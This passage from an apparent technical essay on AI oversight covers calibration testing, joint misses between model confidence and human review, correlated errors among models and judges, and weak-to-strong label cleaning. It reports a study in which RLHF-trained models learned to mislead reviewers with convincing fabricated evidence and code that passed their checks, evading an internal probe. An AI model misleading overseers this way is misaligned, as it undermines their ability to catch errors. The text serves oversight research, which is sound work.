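where $\hat p = 0.7$, $n = 50$ and $z = 1.96$. It runs from about 56% to 81%. The whole interval lies below 90%, so 50 judgements are enough to show that the model is overconfident at this level, provided the experts' verdicts are themselves right. They aren't enough to set a precise correction. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side would take roughly 320 judgements.

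Confirming good calibration is harder than detecting bad calibration. If 45 of the 50 answers were correct, matching the model's stated confidence of 90%, the confidence interval for its accuracy would still run from about 79% to 96%, so an overseer who can tolerate an error rate of one in ten couldn't rule out a rate of one in five.

Testing discrimination requires a second sample of answers, at lower confidence. Suppose experts also judge 50 answers to which the model assigned about 50% confidence, and find 20 correct. Accuracy is then 40% in this group, compared with 70% in the first group, where the model's stated confidence was 90%. The difference of 30 points has a 95% interval of roughly 11 to 49 points, so confidence separates better answers from worse ones, even though the 90% figure is too high. If accuracy had been 70% in both samples, the overseer would have no evidence that the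 model's confidence could help choose which answers to review.

These intervals assume that the answers are independent. Manuscripts in one family can depend on the same argument, and the single sign error in October invalidated three manuscripts. Fifty manuscripts from ten families may provide little more information than ten independent results, so the overseer should sample families and take one result from each.

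### When experts judge only the easy answers

Random selection does little good if experts then finish only the answers that are easiest to check. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence. It is right on 85% of the 600 that are easy to check and half of the 400 that are hard to check, so its true accuracy is 71%.

Experts finish reviewing 480 of the easy answers and 80 of the hard ones, and find 448 of the 560 correct. The apparent accuracy is 80%. Its interval, about 76% to 83%, doesn't contain the true value. Reviewing more answers in the same proportions would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

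If the overseer knows which answers belong to each group, they can weight the two accuracies by the groups' original sizes:

$$0.6 \times 85\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 71\%.$$

Weighting works only if the answers experts finished checking in each group are typical of that group. If experts also gave up on the most obscure of the hard proofs, and those were wrong more often, the weighted figure would still be too high.

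A single counterexample can refute a false theorem in an afternoon, while accepting a long proof may take months of reading. Early verdicts would then include too many errors and make the model look worse than it is. Formal checking instead favors correct answers, because only a correct result can end up with a completed proof. The first verdicts to arrive therefore mix both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

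The safest course is to include the answers that experts couldn't judge when estimating accuracy. Suppose experts check 50 randomly chosen answers and find 32 correct and 8 wrong, but can't decide on the other 10. Accuracy among the decided answers is 80%. Among all 50, it lies between 64%, if every undecided answer is wrong, and 84%, if every one is right, before allowing for sampling error. An overseer can narrow this range by giving the experts more time on the 10 undecided answers, which is usually more useful than having them judge 10 new, easier ones.

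## Estimating whether reviewers miss the same errors

Under confidence-triggered review, an overseer catches an error only if the model's confidence is low enough to trigger a review and the expert then notices the error. A more cautious overseer could have experts read the confident answers too, and hold back any answer that has low confidence or that the expert doubts. The only errors to get through would then be joint misses, where the model is confident and the expert doesn't notice the error. The overseer can't calculate the number of joint misses from each check's failure rate alone, because both checks may fail on the same tasks.

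### Counting joint misses

A tester needs a set of outputs with known errors. For each error, the tester records whether the model's confidence fell below the review threshold. Reviewers then judge all the outputs, including those above the threshold, without seeing the confidence. Each error falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the confidence was below the threshold and whether the reviewer noticed the error. The tester counts the errors in each group separately at each level of difficulty.

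Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a similar protocol for software, where a model writes code and a person or another model checks it. The protocol mixes flawed outputs with matched correct ones, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It also uses both the model's own errors and errors from other sources. If a reviewer misses 40% of the model's own errors and 20% of the others, the ratio is 2, which means the reviewer is unusually bad at spotting this model's mistakes.

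Planted errors work better for testing reviewers than for testing confidence. A model that rates an altered answer is judging text it didn't write, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed how much a model's confidence depends on whose answer it seems to be. The joint count therefore needs mostly natural errors, but these have to be found before they can be counted. If experts find them by reading the outputs, the test leaves out whatever the experts missed, and joint misses look rarer than they are. A thorough set of program tests, or the outcome of a forecast, can reveal errors without relying on a reader.

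### Why multiplying the miss rates goes wrong

Suppose a tester has a sample of 100 model errors on easy tasks and 100 on hard ones. The confidence check misses 20% of the easy errors and 80% of the hard ones, while reviewers miss 10% and 70%. Within each difficulty level, the two checks miss errors independently.

| | 100 easy errors | 100 hard errors | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence doesn't flag the error | 20 | 80 | 100 (50%) |
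| Reviewers don't notice the error | 10 | 70 | 80 (40%) |
| Neither check catches it | 2 | 56 | 58 (29%) |

The two checks miss 50% and 40% of errors overall, and both miss the same error 29% of the time. Multiplying the overall miss rates gives only 20%, which is too low because both checks fail mostly on the hard tasks.

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the general rule in 1985, for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Ghanem applies it to a model and its reviewer, and it works the same way for confidence and review. Let $c(x)$ be the chance that confidence misses an error on task $x$, and $r(x)$ the chance that a reviewer misses it. If the two checks fail independently on any given task, the joint miss rate is

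$$J = \mathbb{E}[c(x)\,r(x)] = \mathbb{E}[c(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[r(x)] + \text{Cov}\bigl(c(x), r(x)\bigr).$$

The first term is the product of the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the two miss rates tend to be high on the same tasks. In the example, both rates are 30 points below their average on easy tasks and 30 points above it on hard ones, so the covariance is $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, which is the missing 9 percentage points.

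The covariance can also be negative. If reviewers missed 70% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, perhaps because they skimmed whatever looked routine, joint misses would fall to 11%. Their average miss rate would still be 40%, but they would catch most of the errors that confidence misses.

An experiment by Knight and Leveson in the 1980s made the concern about shared failures prominent. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by running several independently written programs and taking a vote. Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs written to one specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ghanem describes two 2026 studies that repeated the idea with AI-written code. In one, by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 48 programs from five coding agents shared many failures, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous.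 A vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so checks can be very useful even when they miss some of the same errors.

In the example, reviewers miss 58% of the errors that confidence doesn't flag, but only 22% of those it does. An overseer who measured reviewers only on flagged outputs would therefore expect far too much from them on the rest. (An audit that uses the same reviewers would undercount errors for the same reason.)

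Independence within each level is also an assumption. Without it, the miss rates only set limits on the joint miss rate. On the hard tasks, confidence misses 80 of the 100 errors and reviewers miss 70, so both miss between 50 and 70. On the easy tasks, both miss between 0 and 10. Over all 200 errors, the joint miss rate lies between 25% and 40%. The overall miss rates alone would allow anything from 0% to 40%, so separating the levels narrows the range considerably, even if nobody has checked which individual errors both missed.

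Testing whether reviewers miss the same errors as the confidence check takes a large sample. With 100 hard errors, the confidence check flags only 20, so the comparison between flagged and unflagged errors depends on a very small flagged group. Reviewers' miss rates would have to differ by more than about 22 percentage points between the two groups before the tester could be reasonably sure that the checks weren't independent.

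### What people overlook as questions get harder

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) report in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that people often overlook errors on hard questions. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting text. Each question's difficulty, from 0 to 100, was the percentage of people expected to get it wrong.

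The researchers sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals and text that didn't answer the question. Early models often avoided questions, while larger models with more post-training gave plausible wrong answers much more often than early models did. In a separate experiment, people judged whether answers were correct. The researchers found that at every level of difficulty, even the lowest, the models made errors and people missed some of them.

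Avoidance works as a crude confidence signal because an overseer can see that the model hasn't answered. When a model guesses instead, its errors come without that signal. People are also likely to overlook these errors if the questions are hard, so guessing should increase the number of errors that both the confidence signal and the human reviewer miss. The study can't show how many such errors there were, because it didn't record a confidence score for the errors that people judged.

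Its models are also old. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but describe them as anecdotal. At least one newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, avoids questions far more often, declining about half of those in SimpleQA. Schellaert concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that having users correct errors "is not the solution". That is a reasonable worry about everyday use of chatbots, but specialists with enough time may do much better.

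### Training a model on human approval

Training can make errors harder for people to notice even when the questions stay the same. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people would rate highly.

Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the first using a reward model that imitated human judgements, either of answers to this kind of question or of chatbot replies in general. In a pilot study, reviewers usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the second model for programs that passed the two simplest tests.

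They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the outputs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
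| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, so the higher approval was mostly undeserved. The comparison uses the same questions before and after training, so the increase can't come from a shift towards harder ones. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, because reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

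After training, the model's wrong outputs got past the reviewers' usual checks. Wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests a reviewer wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. The programs were also harder to read. On the reading questions, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence.

If reviewers miss 48% of errors instead of 30%, joint misses rise by about 60%, even if the model's confidence misses as many as before and the two checks remain independent. Wen and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but they did try a probe of the model's internal states, using a method that had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The probe did little better than chance on the wrong programs from their own model. A signal that works on one kind of error may therefore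 not help with the errors that reviewers have started to miss.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true rewards, based on the correct answer or on passing every test, to find out whether the imperfect rewards had caused the harm. Accuracy improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the model's arguments for its answers remained unconvincing, and reviewers often said they were unsure. On the programs, reviewers became more confident and better calibrated. These results suggest that most of the harm came from rewarding apparent correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

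The models were small, and three minutes is very little time to check an answer against a long passage. Reviewers were close to guessing between two options even before training. But developers can only use true rewards where somebody or something can check the answer. They have to rely on someone's judgement for tasks that nobody can readily check, so this problem could be worst on those tasks.

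### Confident wording

The formula assumes that the two checks fail independently on a given task. The model's wording could break this assumption, because an answer the model is confident about may also sound confident to the reviewer. Suppose the model's confidence misses half the errors at one level of difficulty. Reviewers miss 60% of those errors because they sound certain, and 40% of the others because they sound hesitant. Each check then misses half the errors overall. If the checks were independent, both would miss the same error 25% of the time, but here both miss it 30% of the time.

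In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how models use such wording and how people respond to it. They asked three models to answer exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and to include a phrase expressing their certainty. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For the two Llama models, the figures were 39% and 49%.

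The Llama models' accuracy was about the same whatever wording they used, and GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain. When wording is so weakly related to accuracy, the overseer can learn little from it, but the wording can still persuade the reviewer.

In a second experiment, bilingual participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied too heavily on confident phrases in every language. Japanese answers contained more hedges, but participants were more likely to ignore hedges in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedges didn't make them safer.

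Participants had almost nothing except the wording to go on, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much wording affects an expert reading a full proof. Wording still matters for measuring joint misses, because reviewers who can't see the confidence score can still see confident wording. A tester can have some reviewers read the original outputs and others read versions rewritten in one uniform style. If joint misses are less common with the uniform style, the original wording contributes to them.

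Deleting the hedges wouldn't be a fair comparison, because people rely even more on plain statements than on explicitly confident ones, according to earlier findings that Rathi and colleagues cite.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by reading the model's verdict before forming their own. Ghanem recommends recording the reviewer's judgement first and proposes testing whether the order matters by measuring how much more often reviewers miss the model's own errors than other errors, with the verdict shown either before or after they judge. The effect of order is a hypothesis with only indirect support so far, such as a study that found that people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

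### When the reviewer is another model

An overseer who doesn't have enough experts may use a second model to review the first model's answers, or to help a human review them. The second model's usefulness depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Error consistency, an older measure that they build on, compares the observed agreement with this expected level:

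$$k = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

If the two models in fact agree on 91% of questions, $k$ is 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues' own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

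One study compared 130 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions, grouping models of similar accuracy and comparing only those from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

Although that rise is small, a second model can still be less useful on hard questions. Suppose the similarity $k$ is 0.3 at every level of difficulty. If both models are right 90% of the time, the second is wrong on 37% of the questions that the first gets wrong. If both are right only half the time, it is wrong on 65% of them. The share of the first model's errors that the second answers correctly therefore falls from 63% to 35%, even though $k$ is unchanged.

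If the second model gives the same wrong answer, comparing the two won't reveal the error. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Overlap was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models regardless of company.

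Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers, and a second model reviewing them is wrong on 65 of the same questions. If the second model gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those 65, it approves 39 of the errors. If the two matched only at the random rate of a third, it would approve about 22.

However, picking at random is a low baseline for how often independent models would agree. Question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so even unrelated readers would often choose the same one. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the overlap, especially between accurate models, because two models that both give the true answer are then marked as sharing an error. Both effects could explain part of the high agreement and part of its rise with accuracy.

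The consequences for model reviewers appeared in both studies. Kim and colleagues marked models against a judge model's own answers, and weaker models came out looking more accurate than they were. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers without a key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a larger Llama model on 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% compared with 41%. (Similarity also affects what a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor's labels.)

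More recent models make fewer errors, but a small test suggests that they still share some. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and three other models 100 questions in English and Turkish. Half of the questions were new. The models got 97.7% of the answers right. Five questions received more than one wrong answer, and the wrong answers to each question were all the same option.

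The test produced only 23 errors. Three of those five questions had just two wrong answers each, which could have come from one model answering in both languages. The result fits the larger studies but adds little evidence.

### A correlation that partly comes from the outcome

Forecasting seems to offer a direct measurement of shared error. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 questions that had already resolved. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models work almost like a single forecaster.

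This measure produces high correlations even between forecasters who share no mistakes. Imagine two people who know nothing about the questions. Each writes 50% plus or minus some random noise, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the noise has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between the two people's errors is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86.$$

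That correlation is higher than the models' figure, although the two sets of forecasts are unrelated. It comes from subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared weakness.

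### Whether people and models fail on the same tasks

High overlap between two models' errors is weak evidence that a human reviewer would make the same errors. Ghanem argues that people and models should share fewer errors than models share with each other, because people and models learn from different data, by different processes and for different purposes. As evidence, he cites images subtly altered to fool a classifier. These often fool other classifiers too, but they affect people only under severe time limits, and then much less. If mistakes in ordinary work follow the same pattern, a human reviewer would catch many errors that a second model would miss.

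Sun, Li and colleagues found that people and models were unsure about different questions, which gives this view some support. But they measured people's and models' confidence in their own answers, and a reviewer has to judge someone else's. The altered images in their study are also an extreme case, and a wrong step deep in a proof may be hard for both people and models to spot.

Human and model errors may overlap more than Ghanem expects, because language models learn mostly from what people write and can pick up common misconceptions. Spiro looked for this by comparing the average bias of human and model forecasts across five subjects, such as economics and health. The correlation was 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for those that resolved afterwards. Neither figure is reliable, because there were only five subjects and some groups of questions were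 very small.

Training on human approval is a stronger reason to expect reviewers to miss the same errors as the model. Even if a model's errors start out unrelated to human weaknesses, training rewards the errors that people fail to notice. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen within a single round of training. The case for human reviewers is therefore strongest when the model's rewards came from something other than human judgement.

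None of these studies records both a confidence score and an independent human judgement for the same errors at each level of difficulty. Zhou and colleagues come closest on difficulty, and Wen and colleagues on how training changes human judgement, but neither checked whether people missed the same errors that a confidence threshold would have missed. The size of the covariance for current models on hard tasks is therefore unknown.

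An overseer who collects the table can use it to choose reviewers. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and its low confidence flags 50 of them. A human expert and a second model each review all 100, with these invented results.

| | Human expert | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors noticed, out of 50 | 30 | 48 |
| Unflagged errors noticed, out of 50 | 30 | 22 |
| All errors noticed | 60 | 70 |
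| Joint misses | 20 | 28 |

The second model is a better reviewer than the expert overall, and much better on flagged outputs, but it misses more of the errors that the first model was confident about. If the overseer can have each output read only once, the best arrangement is for the second model to read the flagged outputs and the expert to read the confident ones, which catches 78 errors. This reverses the usual plan, in which the expert reads only the flagged outputs.

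## Using a strong model's confidence to find wrong labels

Labels on hard questions are sometimes wrong. If a model is better at a task than its weak supervisor (the person or model that labels its training data), a confident answer that contradicts a label is a reason to doubt the label. An overseer can then ask an expert to check the label or give it less weight in training. This works only if the model's confidence is still informative on those questions. If the model is just as confident when it is wrong, the overseer will end up doubting correct labels too.

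### How often the label is the mistake

Suppose every question has two possible answers. The model is right with probability $s$ and the supervisor with probability $w$, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right. The model is right and the label wrong with probability $s(1-w)$, and the reverse happens with probability $w(1-s)$, so

$$\Pr(\text{label wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{s(1-w)}{s(1-w) + w(1-s)}.$$

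The table applies this to 1,000 easier questions and 1,000 harder ones.

| | Model 90% right, supervisor 70% right | Model 60% right, supervisor 55% right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 340 | 490 |
| Disagreements where the label is wrong | 270 (79%) | 270 (55%) |
| Disagreements where the model is wrong | 70 | 220 |
| Both wrong, so no disagreement | 30 | 180 |
| Share of wrong labels among the disagreements | 90% | 60% |

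An expert who checks every disagreement finds 270 wrong labels in both cases, but has to read 150 more disagreements to find them on the harder questions. Errors that the model and supervisor share never show up as disagreements, and these rise from 3% of the questions to 18%.

Dividing the two probabilities gives the odds that the label is the mistake:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{1-w}{w}.$$

These odds are better than even only if the model is more accurate than the supervisor. For a single question, $s$ should be the model's accuracy on answers it gives with the same confidence. If the model has a calibrated confidence of 90% in an answer and a 70% accurate supervisor disagrees, the answer is right 79% of the time rather than 90%, because the supervisor's label is also evidence. If the supervisor is instead right 55% of the time, and the answers the model gives with 90% confidence are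 right only 60% of the time, an overseer who trusts the stated confidence will expect 88% of the disputed labels to be wrong, but only 55% are.

Independence matters here as well. Suppose that on the easier questions both are wrong on 80 of the 1,000 instead of 30. There are then 220 disagreements where the label is wrong and only 20 where the model is. The hit rate rises from 79% to 92%, but the disagreements now include only 73% of the wrong labels. A high hit rate is therefore no evidence that the undisputed labels are right. (The expert who checks a disputed label may also make the same mistake as the supervisor, just as reviewers can miss the same errors as a confidence signal.)

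When a question has more than two options, the label and the model's answer can disagree and both be wrong. If the easier questions had four options and errors were spread at random across the three wrong ones, there would be 360 disagreements. The label would be wrong in 81% of them, but the model's answer would be right in only 75%. Sending a disputed label to an expert is therefore safer than replacing it with the model's answer.

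### Confident learning

Confident learning, a label-cleaning method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2019, chooses which disagreements to act on by comparing the model's confidence with its usual level. For each possible answer $j$, the threshold is the model's average probability for $j$ over the $n_j$ examples that carry the label $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} p_j(x).$$

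An example with a label other than $j$ is suspect if the model's probability for $j$ reaches $t_j$. The model must not have trained on the example, since it could have memorised the label. Counting the suspect examples for each pair of answers gives an estimate of how often labellers confuse one with the other. The overseer can then remove or recheck the suspect examples.

Suppose people have labelled proofs as valid or invalid, and the model on average gives the proofs labelled valid an 85% chance of being valid. That average is the threshold for doubting an "invalid" label, so a proof labelled invalid is suspect if the model gives it a 90% chance of being valid, but not if it gives it 80%. If the model became 5 points more confident that every proof was valid, the threshold would also rise by 5 points, and the same proofs would be suspect. The method can therefore tolerate some kinds of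 miscalibration, but the model must be good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones.

Mixing easy and hard questions causes more trouble. If the model's confidence is rarely above 80% on hard proofs, a threshold of 85% set mostly by easy ones will miss nearly all the wrong labels on the hard ones. Separate thresholds for each level of difficulty would help. The method's estimates also assume that the chance of a labelling mistake depends only on the true answer and not on the particular question, which is a poor fit for a supervisor who fails mainly on hard questions.

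### The auxiliary confidence loss

Instead of cleaning the labels first, developers can let the model resist them during training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The questions came from 22 language datasets, all converted to two-way choices. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

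$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student at 67.5% has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label, even if the label is wrong. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for sticking to its own answer:

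$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\bigl(f(x), f_w(x)\bigr) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\bigl(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\bigr).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer is yes, and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a mismatch between a predicted probability and a target. The last target, $\hat{f}_t(x)$, is the student's own prediction turned into a definite answer, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise.

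The threshold moves with each batch of questions so that exactly half of the student's answers count as yes, which matches the balanced datasets. This stops the student from satisfying the new term by giving every question the same answer. The moving threshold made little difference in most settings but helped significantly in a few. Balancing answers this way is practical only when there are few possible answers, so the method doesn't carry over directly to proofs or long programs.

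The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The gradual start makes sense because a student's answers aren't worth reinforcing until it has begun to learn the task. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the new term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The two targets combine into one, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat{f}_t(x)$, and the pull on the student's score is the difference between the student's probability and this target. Suppose the student gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the label gives that answer 0. In ordinary training, the target is 0 and the pull towards the label is 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.75 and the pull is only 0.15.

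| Student's probability for its own answer | Pull towards a contrary label, ordinary training | Pull at a weight of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.20 (away from the label) |

The last row assumes that 0.55 is above the threshold. Training then pushes a hesitant answer further from the label, so despite its name the term doesn't require the student to be confident. The term also makes the student's probabilities a poor signal of confidence, because training pulls them towards 75% on every question where the label firmly contradicts the student's answer, whatever its real chance of being right. An overseer would have to recalibrate these probabilities before using them for review.

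The loss does not depend on the true answer, so the pull towards the label falls from 0.9 to 0.15 even when the label is right and the student is wrong. The term then makes a confident mistake harder to correct. In the earlier table, the model is wrong in 21% of the disagreements on easier questions and 45% of those on harder ones. The same weight would therefore weaken the correction of 70 mistakes per 1,000 easier questions and 220 per 1,000 harder ones. Raising $\alpha$ assumes that the student is more accurate than the supervisor on the disputed questions, which nobody can check directly without an answer key.

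In the 2023 experiments, adding the confidence term to training mostly helped. After ordinary training, students often agreed with the supervisor on more questions than the supervisor got right, which means they had copied some of its errors. The confidence term reduced agreement mainly on questions where the supervisor was wrong. But it performed slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and on some datasets it didn't help much or made results worse.

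How much the student improves on its supervisor depends largely on how easily it can learn the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so that the student could copy it. The average PGR with the confidence term was 0.05, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. In another test, on science questions, they replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones. The student became much more accurate than its labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. It improved little when it could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly.

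Human errors on hard tasks are unlikely to be random. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be much better at imitating people than their student models were at imitating small models. If so, the published gains would be too optimistic.

### Using the model's answer only when it probably knows

A more selective approach is to replace a label only when the model seems likely to answer correctly. Lang, Huang and Li (2026) did this in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* using the P(IK) predictor of Kadavath and colleagues, which they trained on ARC, a school science test. The student trained on its own answer when the predictor's score for a question was above 0.8, and otherwise on the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

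The student was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the PGR with GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, as the supervisor.

| Test set | Supervisor's labels alone | With the confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 21% | 27% | 35% |

On BoolQ, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than GPT-2, at 62.2% compared with 64.9%. With a better supervisor, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same loss raised the PGR on BoolQ from 18% to 33%. GPT-2's labels probably taught the student so little about BoolQ that the confidence loss reinforced the student's mistakes.

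The fixed cut-off of 0.8 has a similar weakness. By the odds formula, the model's answer is the better choice only if it is more likely to be right than the label. GPT-2 was right on about 65% of the SciQ questions, so a calibrated score of 0.8 justifies replacing its label. The small Qwen model was right on 84%. If it were that accurate on the disputed questions, an answer with a score of exactly 0.8 would be right in only 44% of disagreements, and replacing the label would usually do harm. The cut-off should rise with the supervisor's accuracy.

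Lang and colleagues also tested the predictor under distribution shift by comparing a version trained only on ARC with versions trained on the same kind of questions as each test set.

| Test set | AUROC, trained on the same kind of question | AUROC, trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| BoolQ | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CosmosQA | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun or blank refers to) | 0.73 | 0.64 |
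| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.69 | 0.48 |

They describe this as decent generalisation, which is fair for the first three sets. Winogrande and GSM8K were the hardest sets for the model, and on GSM8K the predictor did no better than guessing. Subject and format changed too, so difficulty may not be the main cause. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about using a predictor trained on easy tasks to repair labels on hard ones. A predictor at chance level selects labels for replacement more or less at random. If the model were right on 60% of questions and the supervisor on 70%, the replacement labels would be right less often than the originals. The main experiments repaired labels only on the first three sets, so they don't show whether repair would work on mathematics.

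### Relying on the supervisor's confidence

The supervisor's confidence can help too. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5–20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when label accuracy was around 60%, but stopped being useful once accuracy reached 70–80%.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, kept all the labels and changed how training measures the mismatch. Standard training minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the supervisor's probabilities $q_i$ to the student's $p_i$. They reversed the order:

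$$\text{forward} = \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The forward version makes the student match all of the supervisor's probabilities, including small, unreliable ones, while the reverse version lets the student concentrate on the answers the supervisor is most confident in.

Working out the pull on the student's score for a two-way question shows that the student's own confidence matters as well. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that student and supervisor give to the student's answer. The forward pull is $p - q$, and the reverse pull is

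$$p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}\right).$$

Suppose the supervisor gives the student's answer only 5%. As the student's confidence rises from 90% to 99%, the pull from forward KL grows from 0.85 to 0.94, while the pull from reverse KL shrinks from 0.46 to 0.07. Reverse KL therefore also makes very confident answers harder to change, whether they are right or wrong.

Yao and colleagues tested it on judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Reverse KL gave a more accurate student than forward KL in all 12 comparisons among GPT-2 models. A related reverse loss also did better than the standard one when they combined each with the confidence term. They proved that, under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the size of their disagreement:

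$$\text{KL}(\text{truth}, \text{student}) \le \text{KL}(\text{truth}, \text{supervisor}) - \text{KL}(\text{student}, \text{supervisor}).$$

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the student could represent the true answers exactly by adjusting only its last layer. This is plausible for tasks the student can already partly do, but doubtful for problems beyond its ability. The theorem also guarantees little in practice, since some students did worse than their supervisors. The models were small, and Yao and colleagues caution that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise, because it gives weight to a supervisor's confident answers even when they are wrong.

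### How testers found wrong answer keys

Wrong labels are common even in tests that experts wrote carefully. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, a notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

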